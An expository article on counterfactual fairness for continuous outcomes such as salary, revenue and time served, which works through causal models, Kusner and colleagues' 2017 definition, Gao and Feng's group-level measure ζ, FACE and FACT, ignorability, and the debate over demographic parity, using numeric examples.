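# Group-level counterfactual fairness for continuous outcomes such as revenue, salary and time served

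## Causal models and the original definition of counterfactual fairness

A decision about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, such as another race or sex. The idea comes from machine learning, where programs learn from past records to predict things such as who will repay a loan. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) because insurers, lenders, employers and police forces were acting on such predictions, and a program that learns from biased decisions can repeat the bias. Other researchers have since applied the idea to amounts such as a seller's revenue, a salary or time served in prison, and to averages over a whole group.

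Both versions need the same few tools from the study of cause and effect. A made-up firm is enough to show them.

### A firm in two equations

Call the characteristic that should not disadvantage anyone the protected attribute, S, with s and s' as its two values. Here it is sex, with S = 0 for a woman and S = 1 for a man. Suppose that sex affects the job grade a person reaches, that grade affects salary, and that sex also affects salary directly:

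sex → job grade → salary, and sex → salary

Job grade is a mediator in this graph: the protected attribute affects it, and it affects the outcome in turn. A structural causal model consists of a graph like this one together with an equation for each variable that has causes in it. Write G for grade and Y for yearly salary in thousands of dollars:

G = 3 + S + U_G

Y = 30 + 8G + 4S + U_Y

The two U terms stand for everything the firm's records leave out, such as talent, luck or a helpful manager. Let U_G be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, let U_Y average zero, and let both be unrelated to sex and to each other. Half the staff are women. Being a man raises an employee's grade by one, each grade adds $8,000 to pay, and being a man adds another $4,000 at the same grade.

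The equations let us distinguish observing a variable from setting it. Only men reach grade 5 in this firm, and the average salary at that grade is $74,000. Now suppose the firm promoted everyone to grade 5. In the model, this means replacing the first equation with G = 5 and leaving the second unchanged. The average salary becomes $72,000, because half of the people now in grade 5 are women, who do not receive the extra $4,000 that men do. The two averages differ because observing that someone is in grade 5 is evidence about their sex, whereas promoting them does not change their sex. Setting the grade to 5 is usually written do(G = 5).

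For sex itself, observing and setting give the same averages here, because sex is linked to the other variables in the model only through its effects. A confounder would change that. Suppose the firm hired few women until recently, so that its older staff are mostly men, and suppose pay rises with age. Some of the difference between men's and women's average pay would then be due to age, which sex does not cause. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) works through a linear case. The effect of setting the attribute depends only on the attribute's coefficient in the outcome equation, while the observed average also depends on how strongly the confounder affects both the attribute and the outcome.

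Many statisticians express these ideas in terms of potential outcomes. Each employee has two salaries, Y(0) as a woman and Y(1) as a man, but the payroll records only one of them. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes the potential outcomes and causal model frameworks as logically equivalent. In practice, however, people who work with potential outcomes do not assume a complete causal graph.

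### One employee's salary as a man

Ana is a woman in grade 4 who earns $65,000. What would she earn as a man? (People disagree about whether this question makes sense for attributes like sex or race.) The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the unobserved factors from what the records show. Ana's grade gives U_G = 4 − 3 − 0 = 1, and her salary gives U_Y = 65 − 30 − 32 − 0 = 3.
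2. Change the attribute: set S = 1 and leave everything else in the model as it was, including Ana's two U values.
3. Recompute. Her grade becomes 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and her salary 30 + 40 + 4 + 3 = 77.

So the model puts Ana's salary as a man at $77,000, which is $12,000 more than she earns.

Her grade had to change with S, because Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not causally depend on the protected attribute. Switching S and holding the rest of her file fixed gives $69,000, which leaves out two thirds of the difference. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains counterfactual fairness this second way, with all other attributes held constant. Under that definition, an employer could keep women out of the higher grades and still satisfy it, as long as it paid men and women in the same grade alike.

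Comparing Ana with a man who is in grade 4 today fails for a related reason. Such a man has U_G = 0, whereas Ana has U_G = 1, so her true counterpart would be in grade 5.

The records often do not determine the unobserved factors exactly. If Ana were a new hire whose salary was still undecided, her U_Y would be unknown. The first step would then give a probability distribution for U_Y, and the third step would give a distribution of salaries.

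A harder problem is that nobody can fully check the equations. Suppose each person has two unrelated factors, one that fixes her grade if she is a woman and another that fixes it if she is a man. The firm's records would look the same, but we could infer nothing about Ana's grade as a man from her good draw as a woman. Her grade as a man could be 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability, giving her a salary of $61,000, $69,000 or $77,000. Her expected gain would fall from $12,000 to $4,000. The average expected gain over all the firm's women is the same in both models, which is one attraction of group-level measures. Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments, and they advise treating any that survive the available tests as provisional conjecture.

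### The 2017 definition

Let Ŷ be a predictor, meaning the output of an algorithm, and let X be everything on a person's record apart from the protected attribute. Write Ŷ(s') for the output the algorithm would have given had S been s'. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every record x and every group s,

P(Ŷ(s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(s') = y | X = x, S = s)

for every output y and every other value s' that the attribute can take.

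Both sides condition on the same actual person, with record x and group s. The left side gives the probability of each output given the person's actual group, and the right side gives the probability of that output had the person belonged to the other group. These probabilities must be equal for every output y, so equal averages are not enough. For example, an algorithm violates the definition if it would offer Ana $62,000 for certain as a woman but toss a coin between $52,000 and $72,000 if she were a man, even though the average offer is $62,000 in both cases.

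Counterfactual fairness is a standard for individuals. A 2022 survey, *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, contrasts it with other causal criteria, which measure discrimination across a group. Kusner and colleagues chose the individual level on purpose, because the average effect can be zero even when there is strong discrimination against half the people and in favour of the other half.

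Counterfactual fairness is also a standard for predictions, and the outcome being predicted may itself be unfair. An algorithm that predicted the made-up firm's salaries perfectly would not meet the standard, because those salaries depend on sex.

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only inputs that the protected attribute does not affect. Leaving out the attribute itself is not enough. If the firm's algorithm recommended pay from grade alone, as 30 + 8G, Ana would get $62,000 as a woman and $70,000 as a man, even though sex is not an input. Adding sex as an input can fix this. The formula 30 + 8(G − S) takes one grade off every man, which cancels the advantage, and Ana gets $62,000 either way.

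Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In a linear version, car colour is X = αS + βU and the accident rate is Y = γU, where S is race and U is aggressiveness. An insurer that regresses accidents on colour alone overcharges members of that race. One that regresses on both colour and race predicts (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)S, which simplifies to γU, because the race term removes exactly what race added to car colour. This works only because race has no effect on accidents in this example. If it did, premiums based on the same regression would include that effect.

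### Demographic parity and its critics

Before 2017 the most familiar standard was demographic parity, which requires an algorithm's outputs to have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | S = s) = P(Ŷ = y | S = s') for every y

A weaker form requires only equal means. Both forms apply to actual outcomes as well as to predictions, and neither needs a causal model. The made-up firm fails even the weaker form, since its women average $54,000 and its men $66,000.

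Loftus and colleagues point out that reaching parity can mean treating very similar people differently because of their group, which the law sometimes forbids. An organisation can also satisfy parity while selecting carelessly. In Carey and Wu's example, it selects qualified people with care from one group and picks at random from the other, but at the same rate.

People turned to causal criteria because the size of a gap between groups is not enough to determine how it arose. The standard example is graduate admission at Berkeley in the fall of 1973, when the university admitted about 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Within departments, the rates were roughly equal, but women had applied more often to the departments that rejected most applicants. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the total vanishes or reverses in the parts. In causal terms,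 department is a mediator between sex and admission. Whether the gap was unfair depends on how one judges the influence of sex on choice of department, and Loftus and colleagues note that applicants chose their fields under social pressures they had not chosen.

Berkeley's admissions fail the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness as well as demographic parity. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) contains a proof that, without confounding, a counterfactually fair admissions process in this example must also satisfy demographic parity. The basic definition counts every effect of sex, including the effect through choice of department. For cases like this one, Kusner and colleagues offer a variant in which the analyst declares some causal paths acceptable. The analyst still has to judge which paths those are, and must state that judgement explicitly to use the causal model.

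Results of this kind led Rosenblatt and Witter to argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) that the two standards amount to the same thing. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, disagreed in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the simplest causal graphs, but it need not when the graph includes a confounder. For example, an algorithm that set pay by age alone would be counterfactually fair, but it would still pay men more in a firm whose older staff are mostly men.

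In the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness, Silva standardises a normally distributed score within each group by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Whether a given woman would keep her standardised score as a man depends on the correlation between her potential scores as a woman and as a man, which cannot be estimated from data because nobody observes both. Ana's two models differ only in this correlation. The counterexample seems decisive against a general equivalence, although parity does imply counterfactual fairness under some strong causal assumptions.

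### The law school example

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from entrance-test scores and earlier grades. They judged that race and sex affect all of these, so no recorded input was safe to use and they built substitutes. One was an estimate of a hidden variable they called knowledge. The other was the part of each student's test score and earlier grades that race and sex do not predict.

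The fair predictors were somewhat less accurate, with a typical error of 0.929 using the first substitute and 0.918 using the second, compared with 0.873 for a predictor that used everything, including race and sex. The paper then simulated the same students with a different race or sex. The ordinary models' predictions shifted when race changed, but barely moved when sex changed, because sex had little effect on test scores or earlier grades in the fitted model. The simulation assumed that the paper's causal model was correct, so it is evidence of how the method behaves when its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about real law students.

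First-year grades are continuous, like salaries. To test for fairness, Kusner and colleagues plotted the full distribution of predicted grades for the actual students over the distribution for their simulated counterparts and looked for any differences.

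## The counterfactual difference in average outcomes

Those plots check less than the 2017 definition requires, because they pool all the students instead of comparing distributions separately for every record x. The two curves can coincide even if many students would have received different predictions, as long as the increases and decreases balance. Comparing record by record is hard for amounts such as grades or salaries, and it gives a yes or no answer rather than a number of dollars or months.

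### Why equal distributions are hard to check

The 2017 definition needs a small change for continuous outputs, because the probability of any exact value is usually zero. Both sides of the equation would then be zero, and it would hold trivially. Silva therefore replaces "= y" with "≤ y" on both sides. For example, Ana's chance of an offer of $60,000 or less must be the same as it would be if she were a man.

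Checking this directly would require many women with exactly Ana's record, and detailed datasets seldom contain even two people who match. It would also require the salaries those women would have earned as men, which nobody observes. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out that Kusner and colleagues avoided this problem for the law students they studied only by assuming the whole causal model.

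Comparing similar people instead of identical ones helps, but it needs a lot of data. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, assume that a student's records reveal an underlying ability. Under their model, counterfactual fairness requires men's and women's predicted grades to have the same distribution at every level of ability. Ability is continuous, so they divide it into intervals. Wide intervals group students of different abilities, while narrow ones contain too few students. At the best width, their bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks only with about the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes roughly eight times as many students, compared with four times as many to halve the standard error of an average.

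The definition also treats all violations alike, whether an algorithm would pay Ana $5 more as a man or $12,000 more. One remedy is to allow each person a small difference. *Towards counterfactual fairness through auxiliary variables* (2024) uses a version that Russell and colleagues proposed in 2017, in which a person's two predictions, given what the records show, may differ by at most δ. This expresses the standard in dollars, but it still applies to every record, so an auditor still has to model every person.

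### Gao and Feng's definition

Gao and Feng (2021), in *Identifying Best Fair Intervention*, average over the whole group instead. They wanted to choose among algorithms that predict clicks on an online advertising marketplace, while limiting how far revenue could depend on customers' sex. They mention that the same limit could apply to salary and time served.

Their starting point is the counterfactual mean, the average outcome that people in group s would have had if they had belonged to group s'. With E for an average, this is

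E[Y(s') | S = s]

The condition S = s means these are still the same people, with whatever talent, luck or history they have. Gao and Feng distinguish this from applying do(S = s') alone, which would set the attribute for everyone, including people already in group s'.

The counterfactual mean difference, ζ (zeta), subtracts the group's actual mean:

ζ(s',s) = E[Y(s') | S = s] − E[Y | S = s]

The brackets are easiest to read from right to left, as the people in s if they had been in s'. For the women in the made-up firm, ζ(1,0) is $66,000 − $54,000 = $12,000 a year.

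Each intervention has its own ζ. An intervention here is a change to how one variable responds to its causes, such as a new click predictor, which leaves the rest of the causal model alone. (This is milder than fixing a variable at one value, as do(G = 5) does.) An intervention is ε-fair if

|ζ(s',s)| < ε and |ζ(s,s')| < ε

where ε is the fairness threshold. The best fair intervention is the one with the highest average outcome among those that pass, and most of the paper is about an algorithm for finding it on a limited budget.

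The definition includes both directions because the two differences average over different people. For instance, if sex affected outcomes only for long-serving staff and most of those staff were men, women might gain little on average from being men, while men would lose a lot from being women.

### Sellers in two categories

Suppose sellers on an online marketplace earn $2.00 a visit in category A and $1.00 in category B, whatever their sex. The marketplace's software assigns listings to categories. Of the visits to men's listings, 60% fall in A, compared with 30% of the visits to women's. The averages per visit are

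men: 0.6 × $2.00 + 0.4 × $1.00 = $1.60

women: 0.3 × $2.00 + 0.7 × $1.00 = $1.30

Suppose also that sex affects earnings only through category and that there is no confounder. If the women had been men, 60% of their visits would have been in A and they would have averaged $1.60. So ζ for women is $1.60 − $1.30 = $0.30 a visit, and ζ for men is −$0.30. Here ζ is the same size as the observed gap because nothing else distinguishes the men from the women.

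The calculation assumes that A would still pay $2.00 a visit if more of its traffic went to women. Silva notes that the 2017 definition applies to each person separately, whereas in practice limited resources often make one person's outcome depend on another's. If A has a limited number of listings, a woman who moves into A displaces another seller. The $0.30 is an average over many separate changes, each to one seller, and does not predict what would happen in a marketplace with only men.

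With ε at $0.20, the current software fails. A replacement might put 50% of men's visits and 40% of women's in A. Men would then average $1.50 and women $1.40, so ζ for women would be $0.10 and the replacement would pass. If men and women make equal numbers of visits, the overall average is $1.45 under either program, so switching to the fairer one would cost the sellers as a group nothing.

A third program puts 90% of men's visits and 50% of women's in A, perhaps because it attracts better-matched buyers. Men would average $1.90 and women $1.50. Both groups would do better than under the replacement, but ζ for women would be $0.40, so the program would fail the constraint. Gao and Feng accept that their constraint can rule out the option with the highest reward. They do not discuss the case in which the disadvantaged group would also have preferred that option. Ruling it out even then seems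 a real weakness in a rule based only on differences.

The example also clears up an ambiguity in their paper about whether a listing's category can change in the counterfactual. It can, as Ana's grade could, because their estimator reweights the variables that the attribute directly affects as though they had come from the other group. At one point the paper describes the counterfactual as varying the attribute "while fixing other attributes in the causal model". Taken literally, this would leave every listing in its present category, and ζ would be zero.

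### Individual fairness implies a zero difference

If an outcome is counterfactually fair for every individual, ζ is zero in both directions. The proof is short.

1. By assumption, Y(s) and Y(s') have the same distribution among people in group s with record x. Equal distributions have equal means (provided the means are finite), so E[Y(s') | X = x, S = s] = E[Y(s) | X = x, S = s].
2. Average both sides over the records that occur in group s. This gives E[Y(s') | S = s] = E[Y(s) | S = s].
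3. People in group s really do belong to s, so their Y(s) is simply their actual outcome Y. The right side is therefore the group's actual mean, and ζ(s',s) = 0. Exchanging s and s' gives the other direction.

The same averaging argument applies when the individual standard allows a tolerance δ. If nobody's expected difference is larger than δ, the group's average difference cannot be either. An intervention that meets this approximate individual standard with δ below ε is therefore ε-fair.

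The proof also implies that if the causal model is right and ζ is not zero, the individual standard fails for at least one person, though it can also fail when ζ is zero. The women sellers' average loss of $0.30 could mean that each of them lost $0.30, or that one in ten lost $3.00 and the others lost nothing. The average alone is not enough to tell which.

A small average difference does not guarantee small differences for individuals, because gains for some members of a group can cancel losses for others. This is why Kusner and colleagues set their standard for individuals. Gao and Feng's constraint limits only the average difference, so they claim too much when they write, about one of their experiments, that the algorithm will keep each customer's reward almost the same if the customer's gender changes.

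*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2022) orders causal measures from the whole population to a single individual, with the measures becoming more powerful as the population narrows. ζ lies between the two ends. When a model gives individual differences, there is little reason to report only their average. *Counterfactually Fair Regression with Double Machine Learning* (2023) compares each person's real and counterfactual predictions, such as a white woman's prediction and the one she would receive as a white man, and evaluates methods by both the bias and the variance of the differences.

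### Predictions, decisions and outcomes

The formula doesn't specify what Y is. Suppose the marketplace also forecasts each seller's revenue, and its forecast is $1.45 a visit for everyone. Then ζ is zero if Y is the forecast, but still $0.30 if Y is actual revenue. The marketplace could truthfully publish either figure, so readers need to know which Y was used to interpret a reported ζ.

Silva objects to applying the 2017 definition, without further argument, to anything other than a prediction. Plecko and Bareinboim had applied it to existing salaries in a made-up firm where two effects of gender cancel. Silva replies that their example contains no prediction and that the definition was never meant to diagnose existing outcomes. Silva would have the firm predict performance and then set salaries by a transparent rule. Silva accepts that the same constraint can be imposed on other variables,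 but says that the claim that gender's effect on them is objectionable then needs its own justification.

When Y is a realised outcome, ζ can include effects that the decision-maker does not control. Women sellers might earn less because of the marketplace's software, buyers' prejudices or the goods they choose to sell. All three would count towards ζ if sex affects them, but the marketplace controls only the first. *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impacts* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a separate problem, because whoever makes predictions has full control over them but often not over the things people want to be free of discrimination.

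Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination*, treat the terms that a decision-maker sets as a separate step between an applicant's characteristics and the outcome. In lending, the terms include the amount, duration and interest rate of a loan, and the outcome is repayment. In hiring, salary is one of the terms and job performance is the outcome. Majumdar and colleagues object that many earlier studies list loan terms among the applicant's characteristics, which hides the bank's part in choosing them.

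For a continuous term such as a loan amount, their measure of total treatment disparity is the expected difference between what people would have received in the other group and what they did receive. This is ζ with a decision as Y. A second measure estimates how often the outcome would change, for instance from default to repayment, if each borrower received the counterfactual terms.

Kusner and colleagues had mentioned another way to audit existing decisions, which is to estimate the probability that a person would have received a different decision in the other group, given the decision actually made. This works for a loan that the bank either grants or refuses. For a salary, almost any effect of sex would change the figure by at least a few cents, so the probability could be close to one whether the effect was small or large. An average difference in dollars is more useful for salaries.

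### Benefits and burdens

A positive ζ indicates a disadvantage for a group when Y is pay and an advantage when Y is prison time. The women sellers' ζ of $0.30 is a disadvantage because they would have earned more as men. Suppose that Black defendants in some court serve 40 months on average and would have served 34 had they been white. Their ζ of −6 months is also a disadvantage, so an analyst comparing the two groups has to reverse one of the signs.

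The definition of an ε-fair intervention uses absolute values, so the sign of the difference doesn't matter. A program that costs women $0.30 a visit fails the definition, and so does one that favours them by $0.30, even if the second is meant to make up for past exclusion. People who object only to the first could use a one-sided condition, which limits how much women would gain by being men but not how much they would lose.

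For some outcomes, it is not obvious whether a higher value is better or worse for the person. Gao and Feng worry about an algorithm that generates a lot of revenue for male customers and little for female ones. If the revenue is what the platform earns from those customers, a low figure for women might mean that the platform serves them badly, or only that it takes less money from them. Gao and Feng's concern is partly commercial, because minority groups may lose interest and leave, and the platform would lose future business.

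Loans raise the same difficulty, since a larger loan is good only for a borrower who can repay it. Majumdar and colleagues therefore judge a disparity partly by its consequences. A disparity may count as discriminatory if the actual terms led to a bad outcome that the counterfactual terms would have avoided. In healthcare, by contrast, they would accept treatment that depends directly on a protected attribute if the patients benefit.

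### A threshold in dollars or in percentages

Gao and Feng say the choice of ε depends on the problem, including the platform and its social and economic conditions. They write it as a fixed amount, which is easy to understand but depends on the unit. A difference of $0.30 a visit is $6,000 a year to a seller with 20,000 visits a year. A fixed amount also doesn't account for the scale of the outcome. A one-month difference in time served is large among people who serve six months but small among people who serve twenty years.

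Dividing ζ by the group's actual mean removes both problems, but the result then depends on which group's mean is used. For women sellers, $0.30 is 23% of $1.30, but for men the same $0.30 is 19% of $1.60. With a threshold of 20%, the software would pass for men and fail for women. The percentage is also unreliable when the mean is close to zero, as it can be for profits.

Ratios have a precedent in American employment practice. Gao and Feng mention the 80% rule, an Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline that compares groups' selection rates to flag possible discrimination. It is not a legal test, and it concerns selection rather than pay. If the marketplace applied it to pay, the software would just pass, because women's actual mean is 81% of their counterfactual mean.

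A threshold can also be a share of the original unfairness. Generali Lince and colleagues regard exact fairness as unreachable in practice. They consider limiting unfairness either to a fixed budget or to a fraction α of the unfairness of the most accurate unconstrained predictor. Under the relative limit, the best predictor is a weighted average of the unconstrained predictor, with weight √α, and the fair one, with weight 1 − √α. They measure unfairness as a squared distance between distributions, so setting α to 25% only halves a difference in average predictions.

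A relative budget allows a company that starts with a larger ζ to end with a larger one. If the rule is to halve ζ, a marketplace that reduces it from $0.60 to $0.30 complies, but one that reduces it from $0.04 to $0.03 does not. This may suit a regulator tracking one company's progress, but it is a poor way to compare companies.

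## Whose average is compared, and when the measure equals the observed gap

In every calculation so far, ζ has been the same size as the observed gap, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. At the made-up firm, women would earn an average of $12,000 more if they were men, and men earn an average of $12,000 more than women. ζ and the observed gap agree only under a condition on how the protected attribute relates to everything else in the model. An analyst who knows that the condition holds can subtract one average from the other and skip the causal model. Otherwise, ζ also depends on whose outcomes the analyst averages.

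### Four differences in one example

Suppose two groups are the same size, and people living in the same place are alike apart from their group and earnings. Members of group 1 earn $60,000 a year in the city and $40,000 in the country, while members of group 2 earn $55,000 and $39,000, so belonging to group 1 raises earnings by $5,000 in the city and $1,000 in the country. The city is home to 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, for reasons that people's own membership did not cause, such as where their grandparents settled. Place is therefore a confounder, and people would stay where they are if their group changed.

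In thousands of dollars, the averages are

group 1: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56

group 2: 0.4 × 55 + 0.6 × 39 = 45.4

so the observed gap is 10.6. To find ζ for group 2, leave its members where they live and pay them as members of group 1. They would average 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48, so ζ(1,2) is 48 − 45.4 = 2.6. Members of group 1 would average 51.8 if they were paid as members of group 2, so ζ(2,1) is 51.8 − 56 = −4.2. Finally, 60% of the whole population live in the city, so the average effect over everyone is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

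Khademi, Lee and colleagues named these causal averages in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019). A decision is "fair on average causal effect" (FACE) if E[Y(s) − Y(s')] = 0 over the whole population. It is "fair on average causal effect on the treated" (FACT) if E[Y(s) − Y(s') | S = s] = 0, an average over group s only. ("Treated" comes from medical trials, where it means the patients who received the drug.) The FACT average is the actual mean minus the counterfactual mean, so it is ζ with the sign reversed. The quantity therefore predates Gao and Feng's paper by two years. Gao and Feng added a threshold, applied in both directions.

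| Quantity | Whose outcomes it averages | Size, in thousands of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Observed gap | Each group's actual outcomes | 10.6 |
| FACE | Everyone, as group 1 and as group 2 | 3.4 |
| FACT for group 2 | Group 2, as group 1 and as itself | 2.6 |
| FACT for group 1 | Group 1, as itself and as group 2 | 4.2 |

With ε at 3, the arrangement passes in one direction and fails in the other, so it is not ε-fair. A court that wanted to compensate group 2 would need the $2,600 figure, which is what its members lose on average. Members of group 1 gain an average of $4,200 from their membership. This figure is larger because more of them live where membership brings the largest gain.

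FACE is an average of the two group effects, weighted by group size, so when one group is a small minority, FACE mostly reflects the effect for the majority. If group 2 were only a tenth of the population, FACE would rise to about 4.0, even though nobody's pay had changed.

FACE can also be zero when neither group's average effect is zero. Suppose membership of group 1 added $4,000 in the city but cost $6,000 in the country. FACE would be 0.6 × $4,000 − 0.4 × $6,000 = 0, yet members of either group would lose $2,000 on average by joining the other.

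### When the observed gap is enough

Suppose that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute, and that it shares no causes, recorded or unrecorded, with the other variables. Then

E[Y(s') | S = s] = E[Y | S = s']

If one group's members had belonged to the other group, their average outcome would have equaled the other group's actual average. The proof takes three steps.

1. Once we set S to s', the model's equations determine each person's outcome from the unobserved factors alone. Y(s') therefore depends only on those factors.
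2. The unobserved factors are unrelated to S, so they have the same distribution in both groups. This gives E[Y(s') | S = s] = E[Y(s') | S = s'].
3. For people in group s', Y(s') is simply the actual outcome Y, so the right side is E[Y | S = s'].

Subtracting group s's actual mean gives

ζ(s',s) = E[Y | S = s'] − E[Y | S = s]

which is the observed gap. Exchanging s and s' only changes the sign, and FACE has the same size as well. The result holds however complicated the route from the attribute to the outcome is, so nobody needs to know the mediators to calculate ζ.

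Statisticians call the condition in step 2 ignorability. A randomised trial guarantees it because chance decides who gets the drug, so the untreated patients would on average have responded to it as the treated patients did. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, point out that almost all the research they found on counterfactual methods for fairness assumes ignorability without randomisation to guarantee it.

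Gao and Feng make it too. They assume that S has no parents in the causal graph, meaning that no arrows point to it, because race and gender are mostly "not determined by outside factors". If this also rules out hidden shared causes, their ζ is the observed gap. An intervention is then ε-fair whenever the two groups' average outcomes differ by less than ε, which is the weaker form of demographic parity with a tolerance. The second inequality in their definition becomes redundant. (Their reweighting of the data still has a use, because it lets them reuse the results of one algorithm to evaluate another.)

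### Shared causes

The equality fails in the city and country example because place affects pay and is associated with group but not caused by it. How often real data are like this depends on the attribute. Fawkes and colleagues are willing to treat birth sex in a whole population as roughly random, but not race. In America, the race a child is born into is correlated with the family's education, socioeconomic status and neighbourhood, all of which affect most later outcomes.

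Gao and Feng's reason therefore does not justify their assumption for race. Even if nothing about a person determines their race, a shared family history can link race to the other causes of their income.

One response is to treat family history as protected too. Kusner and colleagues suggest that if a mother's race is a cause of her child's race, it should normally also be a protected attribute. Suppose group 1's grandparents settled in the city because of their own group membership. If the analyst changes the whole family's membership, place changes along with pay, and ζ for group 2 rises from 2.6 to 10.6, provided there are no other shared causes.

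Fawkes and colleagues object that the parents' race is correlated with the same features one generation earlier, so the problem recurs. They also hold that counterfactual fairness requires including such ancestors. Silva denies that it ever did, and says that the choice of protected attributes is a value judgement that the definition leaves open. On Silva's view, 2.6 and 10.6 are both correct, and anyone reporting ζ has to state which family members' group membership it changes.

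### Selected samples

Even a random attribute can be associated with other causes in a dataset if it affects who is included. Consider a firm that pays skilled employees $80,000 and less skilled ones $60,000, whatever their sex. Half of the applicants of each sex are skilled. The firm hires every man who applies but only the skilled women. On its payroll, women average $80,000 and men $70,000.

Every woman on the payroll would still earn $80,000 if she were a man, so ζ for women is zero, even though the women earn $10,000 more than the men on average. For men, ζ has no clear value, because the firm would not have hired half of them if they were women, and they would have had no salary there. The discrimination happened in hiring, so ζ on the payroll does not measure it.

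Fawkes and colleagues make this argument about the law school data that Kusner and colleagues used. Under ignorability, the men who applied would have looked just like the actual female applicants if they had been born female. But some of them might never have taken the entrance test, and most men who went to college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female. The equality still holds if the data cover the whole population, as a census does, or are a random sample of it. Otherwise the effects of selection would have to cancel exactly, which is hard to justify in practice.

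They also derive a test that can refute the equality, and apply it to the Adult dataset, a set of census records widely used in fairness research. The dataset includes people who meet fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100 a year. Women are 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. The equality requires that a woman's chance of inclusion, divided by the average for women, equal the chance she would have had as a man, divided by the average for men. A woman who meets the rules is certain to be included, so her chance as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1, which is impossible for a probability. The dataset therefore fails the test even if birth sex is random.

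### What this means for the demographic parity dispute

Ignorability is also central to the dispute over whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's proof in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* averages the 2017 definition over each group's records, then treats the groups as interchangeable because it assumes that unobserved factors are independent of protected attributes. They defend this assumption partly on moral grounds, taking the unobserved factors to represent a person's worthiness, which should not depend on race. That is a reason to want independence, but poor evidence that it holds in the data. For example, where someone's grandparents settled has nothing to do with worth, yet it can affect pay and differ between groups.

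For the converse, Rosenblatt and Witter start with any predictor that satisfies parity, declare its output to be the unobserved factor, and then predict that factor. Silva objects that a number constructed this way need not be a cause of anything. Rosenblatt and Witter do say they are considering a setting where they can choose the causal model. But Silva seems right here, because someone who asks whether a firm would have paid its women the same as men needs a model of that firm.

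But half of Silva's reply does not apply to group averages. The standardised score in Silva's counterexample might change for a particular woman if she were a man, but the women's average score would not, so ζ is zero. Without shared causes or selection, ζ is zero exactly when the groups' averages are equal, so Rosenblatt and Witter's slogan is true of averages in that setting.

Silva's point about confounders still holds. In the city and country example, giving every member of group 2 an extra $10,600 would make the averages equal. Group 2 would then average $56,000, but its members would still have averaged only $48,000 in group 1. Their ζ would be −$8,000, larger in size than the original $2,600. Fawkes and colleagues prove a general version for predictions. When the attribute is random in the whole population, every predictor that is truly counterfactually fair satisfies parity in the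 sample if and only if ignorability holds in the sample.

Counterfactual fairness may match a different group standard when selection keeps it from matching parity. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) assume that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute, and work out which standard matches counterfactual fairness in three situations.

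- **Mismeasured outcomes.** Race might affect whether the police report a crime but not whether a person commits it. Here the match is demographic parity.
- **Selection on the outcome.** A hospital might have test results mainly for people who are ill or well off. Here the match is equalized odds, which requires predictions to be independent of group among people with the same actual outcome.
- **Selection on the inputs.** A bank might have data only on people who chose it, a choice that depends on their finances and their group. Here the match is calibration, which requires actual outcomes to be independent of group among people with the same prediction.

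Anthis and Veitch tested this on the Adult data with a simulated protected attribute. With mismeasured outcomes, their counterfactually fair predictor had almost no parity gap (0.05 percentage points). In the two cases with selection, the gap was 13 and 14 points, while the standard their theory predicted held to within half a point. Their results apply only when the association between group and outcome is what they call purely spurious, which excludes cases like the made-up firm, where sex itself affects salary.

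Image classifiers have a similar problem. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) proves that the remaining gap between groups, among images with the same true label, comes from features that the classifier still uses and that are distributed differently in the two groups.

### FACE and FACT in income and police data

Khademi and colleagues estimated both averages on real data. They reweighted the records to estimate FACE, and matched members of one group with similar members of the other to estimate FACT. They called a result discriminatory if it differed significantly from zero.

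Statistical significance is a poor substitute for a threshold such as ε. In data simulated to contain no discrimination, two of the four working matching methods gave p-values below 0.05 for effects of about 10⁻¹⁶. The researchers sensibly disregarded these results.

The analysis of the Adult data used 46,033 people, with sex as the protected attribute. The outcome was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, so the results are odds ratios and don't measure how many dollars women lose. For FACE, women's odds of earning that much were 0.34 times men's. For FACT, averaged over women, the ratio was between 0.52 and 0.56, depending on the matching method. (Exact matching on all 45 features produced no pairs.) If these estimates are accurate, men would lose more by being women than women would gain by being men. But the FACE estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 0.17 to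 0.70 that includes all the FACT estimates.

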